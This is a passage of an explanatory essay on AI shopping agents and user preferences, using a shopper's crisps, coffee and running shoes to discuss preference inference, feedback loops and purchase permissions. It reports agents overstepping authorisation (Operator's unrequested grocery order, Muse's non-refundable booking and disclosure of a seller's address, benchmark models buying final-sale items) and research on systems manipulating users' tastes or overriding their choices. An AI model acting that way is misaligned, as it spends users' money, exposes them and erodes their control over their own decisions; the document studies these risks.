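The table uses invented values of v = 2, W = 1 and q = ½.

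| Chance that impulse takes over (p) | Average handfuls eaten | Net benefit to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ½ | 3 | 1 |
| ⅔ | 4 | 0 |
| Above ⅔ | None, if she decides in advance | Below 0 if she starts |

As the crisps become harder to resist, she eats more but benefits less, until she is better off not opening the packet. An agent that counted only packets would infer that her appetite was growing, until she suddenly stopped. Kleinberg and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why people who delete a social media account were often its heaviest users.

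They don't conclude that the host should ban chips. Someone who empties a bowl of salad would probably be glad of a refill, and chips aren't so harmful that serving none is best. Some people can't stop eating nuts while others have no trouble with them, so Ruth's agent can't use a general list of tempting foods to work out which of her purchases she regrets.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are Ruth's real ones, and they acknowledge that this is a perspective they have chosen. The number of handfuls is not evidence for or against it.

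### Two explanations for every packet

Perhaps an agent with enough data could work out for itself which purchases were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it can't do so from behaviour alone. They split a person into two parts. The reward function, R, describes what she wants. The planner, p (no relation to the p above), is whatever turns her wants into actions, including all her biases and lapses. Together they produce her policy, π, which is what she would do in every possible situation:

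p(R) = π

The agent sees only π, and many combinations of p and R produce the same one. Here are two for the crisps:

- Ruth wants crisps, and does whatever best serves her wants.
- Ruth wants to avoid crisps, and does whatever worst serves her wants.

Both predict a packet every Friday. In the Bayesian calculation for the coffee, each order changed the odds because the two descriptions of Ruth gave it different probabilities. Here the probabilities are the same, so even a thousand Fridays wouldn't change the odds. Even an agent that already predicts the person perfectly, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, can't choose between the two. For any set of wants, some planner would turn it into Ruth's exact behaviour.

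The paper's main result is that preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given explanation. The second explanation above is just the first with both parts reversed, which takes very little extra code. An even simpler explanation is that Ruth wants nothing in particular and buys crisps on Fridays regardless. The account most people would find sensible, in which she likes salt, cares about her health and gives in when she is tired, needs a longer program. This last claim is less secure than the others. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence about how complicated human irrationality is, but call it a conjecture.

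Ruth may value her Friday treat, or she may prefer to skip it but give in at the end of a long week. Her receipts fit both explanations, and both are plausible, unlike the idea that she always does the opposite of what she wants.

People nevertheless tend to agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't supply these, so somebody has to build them into the agent. Several could help with the crisps:

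- People rarely aim for the opposite of what they do.
- What someone says calmly and unprompted is evidence of what she wants.
- People make more mistakes when they are tired, hungry or looking at the product.
- Regret the next day counts for more than eagerness beforehand.

Under the second and third assumptions, the agent would lean towards "fewer", but both could be wrong about Ruth. On a Monday, when she isn't tired, she may underrate how much she looks forward to the end of the week.

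Knowing why someone acted can reveal a goal that the action alone leaves unclear. In the paper's example, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob is betting as though his is even better, and she pays to see his cards. Either she wants his money and trusts the odds, or she wants to flatter him by losing and trusts his confidence. These goals are opposites, and to tell which one she has, one would need to know whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob. An agent can't observe Ruth's reasoning directly, but it can ask her what the crisps are for. It would learn something different from "They're how I know the week is over" than from "I don't know, they're just there". To use either answer, it still has to assume that she is a fair judge of herself.

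### What happens when people order groceries in advance

If Ruth wants different things on Monday and Friday, when she orders should affect what she buys. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2010), in *I'll Have the Ice Cream Soon and the Vegetables Later*, looked for this effect in more than a million orders that a North American online grocer received in 2005. They included only orders completed one to five days before delivery. The average order had 58 items and cost about $155.

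The researchers compared each customer's orders with that same customer's other orders, because anxious planners might both order early and eat more vegetables. They also controlled for the week, the days of ordering and delivery, and the time since the last delivery. To classify the groceries, they asked 154 people to rate 117 categories on how much each was a "want" (an indulgence) and how much it was a "should" (something one buys for virtuous reasons). Cookies were rated the most extreme want, and oral hygiene products such as toothpaste were rated the most extreme should. A separate list of "treats", based on an earlier survey, included potato chips.

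People spent about 2.0% ($2.70) less for each extra day between order and delivery. The mix of groceries also changed for orders placed two to five days ahead.

| Part of the order | Average spending | Change in its share per extra day |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | $39.00 | +0.24 percentage points (about $0.37) |
| Ten strongest "should" categories | $21.84 | +0.12 points ($0.19) |
| Ten strongest "want" categories | $7.21 | −0.06 points ($0.09) |
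| Treats, including potato chips | $14.91 | −0.04 points ($0.07) |

All four changes go in the direction the theory predicts, but they are tiny. Ordering five days ahead instead of two would cut spending on treats by about 21 cents an order. Even if the whole cut came out of crisps at $3 a packet, Ruth would buy only one packet fewer about every 14 orders. The result for treats is also statistically the weakest of the four.

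The pattern does not hold for the shortest delay. Next-day orders, 74.4% of the total, contained no more indulgences than orders for two days ahead. To find out why, Milkman and colleagues asked 230 people to imagine placing an order. Those ordering for tomorrow listed more food for particular meals and less for the cupboard, and respondents said that food for planned meals was more often a "should". If that is the explanation, Ruth might gain as much from planning Friday's dinner as from ordering it on Monday.

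The customers chose when to order, so the study can't show that ordering early caused the difference. Milkman and colleagues say people may plan ahead in the same weeks that they eat well. People may also spend less on early orders because they don't yet know what they will need, which has nothing to do with self-control.

The study also doesn't compare ordering ahead with buying something to eat at once, which is the comparison that matters most for present bias. In the formula above, β separates now from later, and every order in the study was for later. A present-biased shopper would value Friday's crisps the same way whether she ordered on Tuesday or Thursday, and would weaken only when she could eat them at once. The small effects therefore suggest that a few more days make little difference once Ruth is ordering ahead, but they don't show that temptation is weak. If she normally picks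 up her crisps on the way home, handing the shopping to an agent could change what she buys more than any adjustment to the order date.

An agent that orders in advance should at least record when Ruth made each choice. If it fills a basket on Monday based on what she grabs on Friday evening, it applies preferences she might not have on Monday. It also decides when to ask her, which may influence her answer. Milkman and colleagues point out that retailers might increase sales by persuading customers to order closer to delivery. An operator that earns a commission has the same reason to make its agent ask shortly before delivery.

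### The case against looking for the real Ruth

Most of the theory so far assumes that consistent preferences underlie Ruth's behaviour. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden deny this in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They say that much of behavioural economics treats a person as a perfectly rational chooser inside a faulty psychological shell, and tries to recover what that chooser wants by removing the errors. But they argue that psychology gives no reason to think anything consistent would remain.

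A cafeteria customer picks cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. The usual explanation is that the display interferes with the customer's true preference. Infante and colleagues ask what the customer would choose with perfect attention, memory and reasoning but the same feelings. The cake might still appeal more when it was at the front. The customer would have made no error of logic and overlooked no fact, and better reasoning doesn't determine how much a cake should appeal to anyone.

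If they are right, the question of what Ruth really wants may have no answer. She sees herself as someone who eats fewer crisps on Monday and as someone who eats them on Friday, and calling Friday's choice the mistake would just favour the view she held on Monday. Some of the evidence for this position comes from researchers who argue against it. Laibson (2010), an economist who co-wrote *How are Preferences Revealed?*, showed in lecture slides what share of employees at a typical firm join a pension plan: 40% if they have to sign up, 50% if signing up takes one tick, 70% if they must choose either way, and 90% if the firm enrols them automatically. He asks which of these is the normative preference. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise cite research in which people's judgements of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

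The second objection is that even if Ruth does have a considered preference, it doesn't follow that her agent may enforce it. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann model a machine that tries to maximise the true preferences of an imperfectly rational person. The machine gains by overriding the person's choices, since it can then make the person act as a rational version of themselves would. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a danger, and add that their mathematics doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination. Beshears and colleagues believe in normative preferences, but say they would choose consumer autonomy over government paternalism "without hesitation" if they had to pick one.

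An agent that overrules Ruth may also annoy her into doing the opposite. The law professor Bartholomew (2026) describes a study in *What we lose when AI does our shopping* in which people booking travel were told that their choices were predictable, and then deliberately picked trips that didn't fit their stated preferences. He also argues that people express who they are through small purchases, such as fair-trade coffee. By that standard, Ruth loses something if software chooses her diet for her, even if it chooses well.

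These are strong objections to an agent that removes the crisps on its own initiative, but they are weaker as a defence of buying whatever the record predicts. If there is no inner Ruth with true preferences, her Friday purchases can't reveal what those preferences are. Her request for fewer crisps is also part of her behaviour, just as her purchases are. Someone who rejects the idea of true preferences can still think that an agent ought to respond when its user asks for help.

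The cafeteria argument also doesn't apply to plain mistakes of fact. If Ruth orders coffee pods for a machine she doesn't own, the agent can treat the order as an error without a theory of her inner self.

### Four policies for a Friday

Suppose Ruth's agent is putting together her weekend groceries. It could buy the crisps, leave them out, ask her, or follow a rule she set earlier.

| Policy | If Ruth's considered wish should decide | If nobody should overrule her choices |
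|---|---|---|
| Buy | Repeats a lapse, unless she endorses the packet | Fits what she does but ignores what she asked for |
| Omit | Right only if the agent has understood her wish and knows this is a Friday to skip | Wrong, especially if it doesn't tell her |
| Ask | Good, if it asks at a calm moment | Good, though the agent chooses the moment |
| Follow her rule | Best, while she still agrees with it | Acceptable, if she wrote it and can change it |

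If the agent buys the crisps, Ruth can at least see what happened when they arrive, and she can eat them, give them away or complain. The purchase costs her a few dollars and weakens her resolve a little. But this policy would never lead to fewer crisps, and the steady supply might even strengthen her taste for them.

Leaving the crisps out is the only policy that can fail without her noticing. If the agent doesn't tell her, she may think the shop was out of stock. The agent would also be acting on one sentence from January, which she may no longer mean. Telling her lets her add them back, so the policy becomes a way of asking with "no" as the default.

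That default matters because, as Laibson's figures suggest, people often go along with whatever happens when they do nothing. An agent could therefore largely determine the answer by pre-ticking a box. To avoid this, it could show the crisps with neither "yes" nor "no" selected and require a choice, which Beshears and colleagues call an active decision. The answer would still depend on timing. By the present bias formula, the same neutral question gets a "no" on Monday and a "yes" if the crisps would arrive within minutes. Weekly questions would also be tiresome, and each one would remind her of crisps.

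It seems better for the agent to ask once about the habit than to ask about each packet. It could say, "You've bought crisps on 50 of the last 52 Fridays, and you told me you'd like to eat fewer. Do you want me to do anything about that?" Ruth might answer that she wants one packet every other Friday, or 26 a year instead of 50, which is precise enough for an agent to follow. She might also say that 50 sounds fine now that she has heard the number. In that case she has dropped the stated preference, and the agent should stop raising it.

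The two positions disagree most when the rule meets a contrary instruction. Suppose Ruth has had a bad week and types "get me some crisps" on a Friday when her rule excludes them. If the agent obeys at once, the rule has little force in the moments it was meant for. If it refuses, it puts the preference she stated on Monday above the one she has on Friday, and Infante and colleagues would ask what justifies that. Ruth can settle this herself when she makes the rule. She might want one reminder before the agent buys, or a day's delay on any change. People do sometimes choose to restrict their own later choices, and Beshears and colleagues mention a company, stickK, that lets them sign commitments with money at stake. If Ruth hasn't asked for anything so strict, the agent should mention the rule once and then buy the crisps, because they are legal and cheap and the choice to eat them is hers.

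The rule is not proof of what Ruth endorses, since she might make it with good intentions and later resent it. But with the rule in place, the agent no longer has to decide which of her conflicting preferences is the real one. It still needs to check occasionally that she wants the rule, preferably not at six o'clock on a Friday.

### What developers ask of their models

The company that makes the underlying model also influences what a shopping agent does. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its models. Anthropic uses it in training and treats it as the final authority on what Claude should be like.

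The constitution asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to care about their long-term well-being. It warns that technology can easily serve short-term impulses at the expense of long-term interests, which Anthropic doesn't want Claude to do. When people rely on Claude, the test is whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. The constitution also treats paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. For the crisps, this guidance appears to rule out both silently removing them and suggesting a larger bag. Asking Ruth or following her rule fits the guidance well, but the model still has to judge how much weight to give each consideration.

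OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which presented a new version in February 2025, says that models should help users make their own best decisions. Models should avoid steering users with an agenda, but should work to understand their goals and give critical feedback. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) lists respect for users' freedom among the Spec's purposes. OpenAI updated the Spec again on 18 August 2026, and according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the main changes concerned teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and honesty about what a model can do. None of these changes directly addresses a user whose immediate and long-term wants conflict. Under the 2025 principles, an agent could point out that Ruth's order conflicts with what she told it, and would then leave the decision to her.

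Neither document guarantees what a shopping agent will do. Anthropic says that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. If the developer is a supermarket, its instruction to suggest snacks on Fridays could outrank Ruth's request for fewer crisps, within whatever limits OpenAI sets.

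## How a wrong profile reinforces itself over time

So far, Ruth has made every purchase in her history herself. Once her agent starts ordering her coffee, it also learns from its own orders. This creates a feedback loop, because those orders become evidence for the profile that produced them.

### Two coffees she likes equally

Suppose Ruth likes coffees A and B equally, they cost the same, and her history contains one bag of each. When the agent reorders, it happens to pick A. Ruth keeps the bag because there is nothing wrong with it. Her history now contains two bags of A and one of B, so the agent assigns a slightly higher probability to her preferring A and is more likely to buy it next time. Bayesian updating doesn't prevent this unless the model is set up to distinguish the agent's orders from Ruth's own.

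If the agent picks each brand with a probability equal to its share of the history, it follows a process called Pólya's urn. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* describes the original version, in which an urn starts with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. Here each ball is a bag of coffee in Ruth's history, and its colour is the brand.

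The first two orders show what happens. The agent buys A both times with probability ½ × ⅔ = ⅓, and B both times with the same probability. It buys one of each, in either order, with probability 2 × ½ × ⅓ = ⅓. So none, one or two bags of A are equally likely. This holds for any number of orders, n. A particular sequence with k orders of A has probability k!(n − k)! ÷ (n + 1)!, and there are n! ÷ [k!(n − k)!] such sequences. Multiplying the two gives:

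P(k orders of A) = 1 ÷ (n + 1)

Every possible split of the orders between the two brands is equally likely. In the long run, A's share settles somewhere between 0% and 100%. It has a 20% chance of ending above 80% and a 20% chance of ending below 20%, so there is a 40% chance that one brand ends up with more than 80% of the orders, even though Ruth has no preference.

If Ruth had no preference and chose each bag herself, each brand's share of her orders would settle near one half. After 24 orders, the chance that either brand made up more than 80% of her history would be about 0.15%, compared with 40% when the agent chooses.

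Luck matters most in the first few orders. The agent's first three orders are all for A a quarter of the time. When they are, there is a 59% chance that A's long-run share will exceed 80%, and only a 6% chance that B will end up ahead.

Orders alone can't show whether a profile has reinforced itself. *Vertex-reinforced random walk on Z visits finitely many states* points out that the shares in Pólya's urn can be read as an observer's estimates of an unknown probability. The urn produces the same patterns of orders as a group of shoppers who choose for themselves, each with a fixed preference, when those preferences are spread evenly from "always A" to "always B". More data makes the share more stable but doesn't reveal whether reinforcement or a fixed preference produced it.

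Ruth loses nothing while the two coffees cost the same. But if A goes up by $3, an agent that has recorded her as loyal to A will keep buying it, which costs her an extra $36 a year on monthly orders. She could also lose out if she came to prefer B slightly, because people rarely return coffee that is only their second choice. Even if she returned one bag of A in ten and the agent deleted those bags from its record, the record would shift towards B so slowly that the number of B bags would have to grow about a thousandfold before the ratio of A to B fell by half.

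Many real agents would favour the leading brand more strongly than the urn does, since an agent that wants to please its user has little reason to buy her second favourite a third of the time. If it always buys the brand with the most orders, it will keep buying its first pick. Other agents might favour the leader more than proportionally without always choosing it. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) describes a result by Rubin for such agents. If an agent weighs each brand by the square of its orders, for example, it will eventually stop buying one of the two.

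The 40% figure shows how far a record can drift when nothing from outside corrects it. It is not an estimate for real shoppers, who change their minds, run into special offers and sometimes buy coffee themselves.

### Keeping the agent's purchases out of the evidence

The first remedy is to record whether Ruth chose each purchase herself, approved the agent's choice, or left the purchase entirely to the agent, since an order confirmation doesn't show which. Her approval is stronger evidence of her preferences than a purchase the agent made alone, but weaker than her own choice, because people often accept whatever they are offered. If the agent counts only Ruth's independent choices, its own orders can't change the profile.

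But then the agent stops learning about coffee when it takes over the coffee orders. It could instead give its own orders some weight, but less than Ruth's, because she would probably have complained about a bag she hated. If each of the agent's orders counts for a fraction w of one of hers, the long-run share follows a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1/w, which is bell-shaped around one half and gets narrower as w gets smaller.

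| Weight of each agent purchase (w) | Chance that one brand ends above 80% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| ½ | 21% |
| ¼ | 7% |
| 1/10 | 0.3% |

Discounting makes a large error unlikely, but it adds no new information about what Ruth likes. To learn that, the agent has to offer her alternatives from time to time. On every fourth order, it could show her both coffees with their prices and neither one selected. Over 24 orders, she would make six real choices. If she had no preference, she would have only a 3% chance of picking the same brand all six times.

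The agent needs to keep those six choices separate from its own 18 orders. If it counts all 24 equally, her choices pull the share towards one half, but so slowly that the history has to grow 16-fold, on average, to halve the error. Offering alternatives without marking them would therefore do little to correct the error in the time a coffee habit lasts.

Offering alternatives also has drawbacks. An unfamiliar bag of coffee is a small risk, and a question takes a few seconds. But a $135 pair of shoes is expensive, so the agent should show Ruth other options before she buys and avoid ordering a pair just to see whether she keeps it.

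### When the user changes

Even a profile built only from Ruth's own choices goes out of date. A common remedy is to give older purchases less weight, using a half-life, the time it takes for a purchase to lose half its influence. With a half-life of h days, a purchase that is t days old counts for:

weight = (½)^(t ÷ h)

| Age of purchase | 90-day half-life | One-year half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 79% | 94% |
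| 90 days | 50% | 84% |
| 180 days | 25% | 71% |
| 1 year | 6% | 50% |
| 2 years | 0.4% | 25% |

Halving the weight of past purchases every 90 days is reasonable for snacks but bad for running shoes. Suppose Ruth buys crisps every week and shoes once a year. If a purchase made today has a weight of 1, then when she next needs shoes, her past crisps purchases have a combined weight of about 18 and her last pair of shoes about one sixteenth. The return that showed she needs a wide fit has almost no influence either. Her allergy to a particular glue, which she mentioned once three years ago, has a weight of about 1/4,600, although allergies don't weaken by half every 90 days. The agent should keep needs like these as fixed conditions until Ruth removes them, and set the half-life for everything else according to how often people buy the product.

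No half-life handles a sudden change well. Suppose a doctor tells Ruth that she has coeliac disease and must avoid gluten. Her years of buying ordinary bread are now irrelevant, but with a 90-day half-life they outweigh her new purchases for the next three months, even if she buys the gluten-free bread herself. If the agent does the buying, it keeps ordering ordinary bread and adding those orders to her history.

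A change in income affects only some of Ruth's preferences. After a pay rise, she may accept a higher price for shoes but want exactly the same coffee. If she loses her job, her $200 monthly limit may have to come down that day, while her taste in shoes stays the same. A new baby mostly adds needs for which she has no purchase history, and some of them change quickly, since a nappy size that was right in March may be too small by May. Her old orders remain good evidence of her own preferences, as long as the agent doesn't mistake purchases for the baby for hers. In all of these cases, one sentence from Ruth about what has changed helps the agent more than any formula for giving older data less weight.

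Ageing old orders can make the feedback loop worse. In the ordinary urn model, each new order matters less as the history grows, so a brand's share settles down. If old orders lose weight over time, new orders keep shifting the share until it reaches 0 or 1 and stays there. With monthly coffee orders and a 90-day half-life, an agent that counted its own purchases in full would usually be close to buying a single brand within about four years. Marking which orders the agent placed itself is therefore even more important when old orders are aged.

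### Preferences that change during a task

Some preferences change within minutes. *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark with 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks, tests whether agents can keep up. A language model plays the user, who may hold four kinds of preference:

- One the user hasn't mentioned and insists on.
- One the user hasn't mentioned and would compromise on.
- One that nothing on sale can satisfy, so the agent has to find out what the user would accept instead.
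- A "triggered" one, which the user forms only after the agent mentions something, as Ruth might with heel drop.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strongest of the five models tested, none of which is still current. It satisfied every preference in at most 29% of the shopping tasks and 21% of the travel tasks. In shopping, it scored at least 0.80 out of 1 on the unmentioned preferences that users insisted on, but about 0.22 on triggered ones, and no model scored above 0.30 on those.

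The test probably makes triggered preferences look harder to elicit than they are. The shopping tasks include only about 35 of them, many for niche options such as a 19-serving tub of protein powder. The simulated user reveals such a preference only if the agent names that exact option, and even then it did so only 78% of the time in checks of its behaviour.

The agents also sent few messages, with most averaging between one and five per shopping task and DeepSeek-V3.2 typically sending none. The researchers had each model state before every step whether it was unsure about the user's preferences, and ask a question if it was. This barely changed the results for the Claude and GPT models. Llama 3.1 70B asked so many questions that it completed only 22.5% of its travel tasks, down from 95.7%.

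ACCORD covers changes within one errand, so it can't show how agents handle a diagnosis or a new baby in the user's life. But an agent that rarely talks to its user while shopping has few chances to learn about either.

### When the agent changes what the user likes

In the urn model, Ruth's tastes stay the same and the profile becomes wrong. But her tastes can also change to fit a wrong profile. If brand A arrives every month for two years, she may come to prefer it, and comparing the profile with her current tastes would then reveal no error.

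*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains why a system might push people in this direction without anyone intending it. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, for example because more products match them. A system that learns by trial and error to maximise satisfaction over a long period can therefore raise its score either by finding better products or by making its users easier to please.

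They demonstrated this on simulated users whose tastes shifted as they chose from what a recommender showed them. One system maximised engagement with only the next recommendation, and another maximised engagement over the long run. A third also maximised long-run engagement, but its score depended partly on how well its recommendations suited the users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed if they had seen items at random.

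| System | Score by users' current tastes | Score by their original tastes | Score by tastes formed from random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next recommendation only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long run, adjusted score | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second system looks best when judged by the preferences users end up with, but worst by the ones they started with. This shows that the incentive can have an effect, but not that it does in real shops. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting that rewarded changing people's tastes, and they designed the simulated users to adopt convenient preferences. They say that nobody has yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

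Two years later, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked which version of a person such a system should satisfy. In their opening example, which resembles the case of Ruth's crisps, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, but eventually asks it for fast food. If the assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health instead of encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content and approves of what it did, though she would have been horrified at the time of her original request.

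In the formal model, the reward function R, which represents what the person values, depends on a state of mind θ that the system's actions can change. A system influences someone if θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. It has an incentive to influence them if every policy that maximises its objective does so. In one example, the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. It loses 100 points at first, because he objects, then gains 100 points at every later step, because he now enjoys the material. Its total is positive from the third step on.

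Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each. The table applies them to Ruth.

| The agent judges a purchase by | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Her tastes at the time | It gains by making her easier to please |
| Her tastes at the end | The same, and her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Her tastes at the start | She can't change her mind |
| Tastes she would have had without the agent | It can't help her improve on them |
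| Her tastes at the time, with all influence forbidden | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Her tastes now, ignoring the future | It may still use influence that pays off at once, as clickbait does |
| One set of tastes chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set of tastes she might come to have, none of which may be worse off than without the agent | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

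The last objective is their own proposal, and they concede that it is too cautious for many systems. It suits a shopping agent better than most, because Ruth can always buy things herself. The agent can restock her coffee, since every version of her wants coffee in the cupboard, but it should not encourage her to eat more crisps, because the Ruth who wants to cut down would object.

The definition of influence covers both good and bad kinds. An agent influences Ruth when it hides sponsored listings that would otherwise have affected her, and also when it suggests a new coffee that she ends up loving. Calling influence illegitimate requires a further reason. In shopping, the obvious reasons are that the agent hid what it was doing, cut off the alternatives, or was changing her choices because someone else paid for it. None of these applies if the agent tells Ruth "this roaster is new, and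 you might like it." But if it quietly stops showing her brand B because brand A pays a commission, it does all three, and that isn't excused if she later comes to like A.

These reasons don't settle a case like Alice's, where the assistant might be open about everything and still talk her out of a wish she was serious about. It would help to know what she thinks about being changed. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't directly express preferences about being changed, and that adding them might better capture which influence is legitimate. Ruth could state hers in advance: "Introduce me to new coffees, but don't try to talk me out of my rule about crisps."

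### Fifteen rounds with simulated shoppers

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also simulates what happens when a recommender repeatedly learns from choices it helped to shape. The study used Amazon data on about 4,900 buyers of office products and 19,400 buyers of toys and games. A language model, Qwen3-8B, played each buyer, starting from that person's real purchases. In each of 15 rounds, a recommender showed every simulated buyer five products, the buyer picked one, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the results.

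They compared two kinds of recommender. Conventional recommenders score each product and show the highest-scoring ones. Generative recommenders generate a product's code piece by piece, from broad groups to fine distinctions, much as a language model writes a sentence.

Both conventional and generative systems usually showed people a narrower range of categories as the rounds went on, though the generative ones generally narrowed less. Different people also saw more similar products under the conventional systems. By the last round on office products, two users' lists shared an average of 22% of their combined products under SASRec, a conventional system, and 6% under OneRec, a generative one.

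All four systems concentrated attention on popular products. Yang and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every product appears equally often and approaches 1 if a few take nearly all the places. For toys, it rose from 0.60 to 0.91 under SASRec. Under OneRec, which was highly concentrated from the start, it rose only from 0.90 to 0.92.

The generative systems also narrowed their recommendations in a way that was only partly visible in the product lists. For office products, the ten most common opening codes, which represent broad product groups, accounted for 27% of recommendations from TIGER, the other generative system, in the first round and 87% in the last. TIGER still varied the details within those groups. A shopping agent could similarly offer Ruth a dozen different dark roasts and never a light one, and she might mistake that for variety.

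The researchers ran each configuration once and didn't check the simulated buyers against real behaviour in the same shops, so they present the results as comparisons between systems, not as estimates of how large the effects would be for real people. The simulated buyers also had to choose one of the five products every time. Ruth can close the page, go to another shop, or decide that she needs nothing this week, any of which would interrupt the loop.

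Simulated users are even less informative about whether an agent's purchases change a person's tastes. Every five rounds, the language model rewrote each buyer's profile based on that buyer's choices. This shows how a language model describes someone whose tastes are changing, but not whether a person who receives the same coffee for two years comes to like it, gets bored with it or stops noticing it, because simulated buyers don't taste what they buy. To find out, researchers would have to send coffee to real people for months, randomly choose who gets the same brand every time, and have everyone taste that brand and an alternative blind at the beginning and the end.

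## When the agent may buy without asking

Ruth's agent has found running shoes that look right. They are wide, well cushioned and available in her size, and the shop has cut the price from $135 to $98. But the shop doesn't accept returns on sale items. Even if the agent is right that Ruth would like the shoes, it shouldn't buy them without asking, because she would be stuck with them if they hurt after half an hour, and she never agreed to take that risk.

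An agent crosses the auto-purchase line when it buys something it should first have confirmed with the user. This is a form of overreach, which means going further towards a purchase, or another action, than the user has authorised. In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator spent $31.43 on a grocery delivery when its user had asked only for a price comparison, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. More recently, a Meta employee complained that the company's agent, Muse, had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests*, which cites Reuters. Meta called that and other complaints "isolated incidents".

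Overreach is harder to identify when the user has given broad permission. Muse also negotiated a Facebook Marketplace sale, gave the buyer the seller's address and arranged a pickup without the seller realising anyone was coming. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, noted that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones it already had. Meta has since said the seller had authorised Muse to send messages for him, according to Infostart's *Ismét ügynökök figyelik minden lépésünket* (2026). He presumably had not meant to authorise the messages that gave out his address and arranged the pickup.

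Having access to Ruth's card doesn't establish what the agent may do with it. Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that Target's terms treat anything its Gemini-powered shopping agent buys as authorised by the customer, but those terms only determine who pays.

### What the line depends on

*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) treats liking and permission as two different functions, and a high value of the first doesn't imply a high value of the second. The first, φ(p, u), is how well product p fits user u. The second, π(p, e, u), is the furthest the agent may go without asking, given the evidence e about this particular offer. It has three levels: don't buy, confirm first, and buy automatically.

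They varied fit and four other factors. The table applies them to Ruth's sale shoes.

| Factor | What it covers | The $98 shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Product information | Whether the evidence resolves the user's main worry | Runners with sore knees praise the cushioning |
| Reversibility | Whether the user can undo a mistake | No returns |
| Price | How the price compares with the user's limit | 70% of her $140 |
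| Urgency | Whether the item may soon be gone | Two pairs left |
| Fit | How well the item suits the user's taste | Good |

Four of the five rows are harmless or favourable, though the low stock may lead the agent to hurry. The lack of returns alone would make most people want the agent to ask first. When Shimizu and colleagues showed people offers that differed from an ideal one only in being non-returnable, nearly everyone chose "confirm first".

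### How far sixteen models went

Shimizu and colleagues built their test from the reviews of real Amazon shoppers who had complained about the same problem, such as poor fit, with at least two purchases. For each shopper, they wrote a purchase request and paired it with a product that was right in every respect. They then made the product worse one factor at a time, and in a few versions they combined several problems. They created hotel booking scenarios the same way, using Booking.com reviews. Ten clothing scenarios and five hotel scenarios, each in 18 versions, made 270 cases.

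Sixteen models from four vendors then decided how far to take each purchase. The researchers varied the user's standing instruction in five steps, from telling the agent to ask if there was any doubt to "Just buy the best match and take care of it yourself", with a request not to check back. A model counted as buying if it at least put the item in the cart. In the main run, 97% of the decisions counted as buying reached checkout or payment.

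| Clothing offer | Bought under the most cautious instruction | Bought under the most permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Everything favourable | 34% | 97% |
| Information missing or contradictory | 0% | 40% |
| No returns | 8% | 83% |

The bottom row describes Ruth's situation. The models that usually stopped at a final sale when told to be careful mostly ignored the final-sale condition once the user sounded relaxed. Someone who says "just sort it out" about a pair of shoes probably means she is busy, and she may not have thought about returns.

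The models differed most in how they handled missing information. Under the permissive instruction, the Gemini models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 still held off buying nearly every time, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini almost never did. In 60% of the purchases made on weak evidence, the model had recorded that the evidence was missing or conflicting. A low-stock notice raised the rate of such purchases by 12 percentage points.

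The user's taste hardly affected what the models bought. When an item was described as a poor match for the user, they bought it 89% of the time. People who saw the same descriptions would have allowed an automatic purchase in only 29% of their answers, even though the item met the user's request, such as one for a hoodie in size M.

Under the three more permissive instructions, the models bought between 91% and 99% of the time whether an item cost 12% or 90% of the user's stated ceiling. At 120% of the ceiling, they bought in 0.4% of cases. With a $140 limit, this is like treating a $126 pair of shoes much like a $17 pair and almost never buying a $168 pair. This may be reasonable, because the test described the ceiling as the amount up to which the agent could buy. But Ruth should also tell her agent how much it can spend on shoes without asking, which may be much less than $140, or zero.

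Models have also shown this weakness in another test. According to Infostart, citing other outlets, Visa tested 22 models from 12 laboratories, and they failed almost 43% of the shopping tasks. In just over half of those failures, the model recommended a purchase that didn't meet the shopper's needs.

### What people would have allowed

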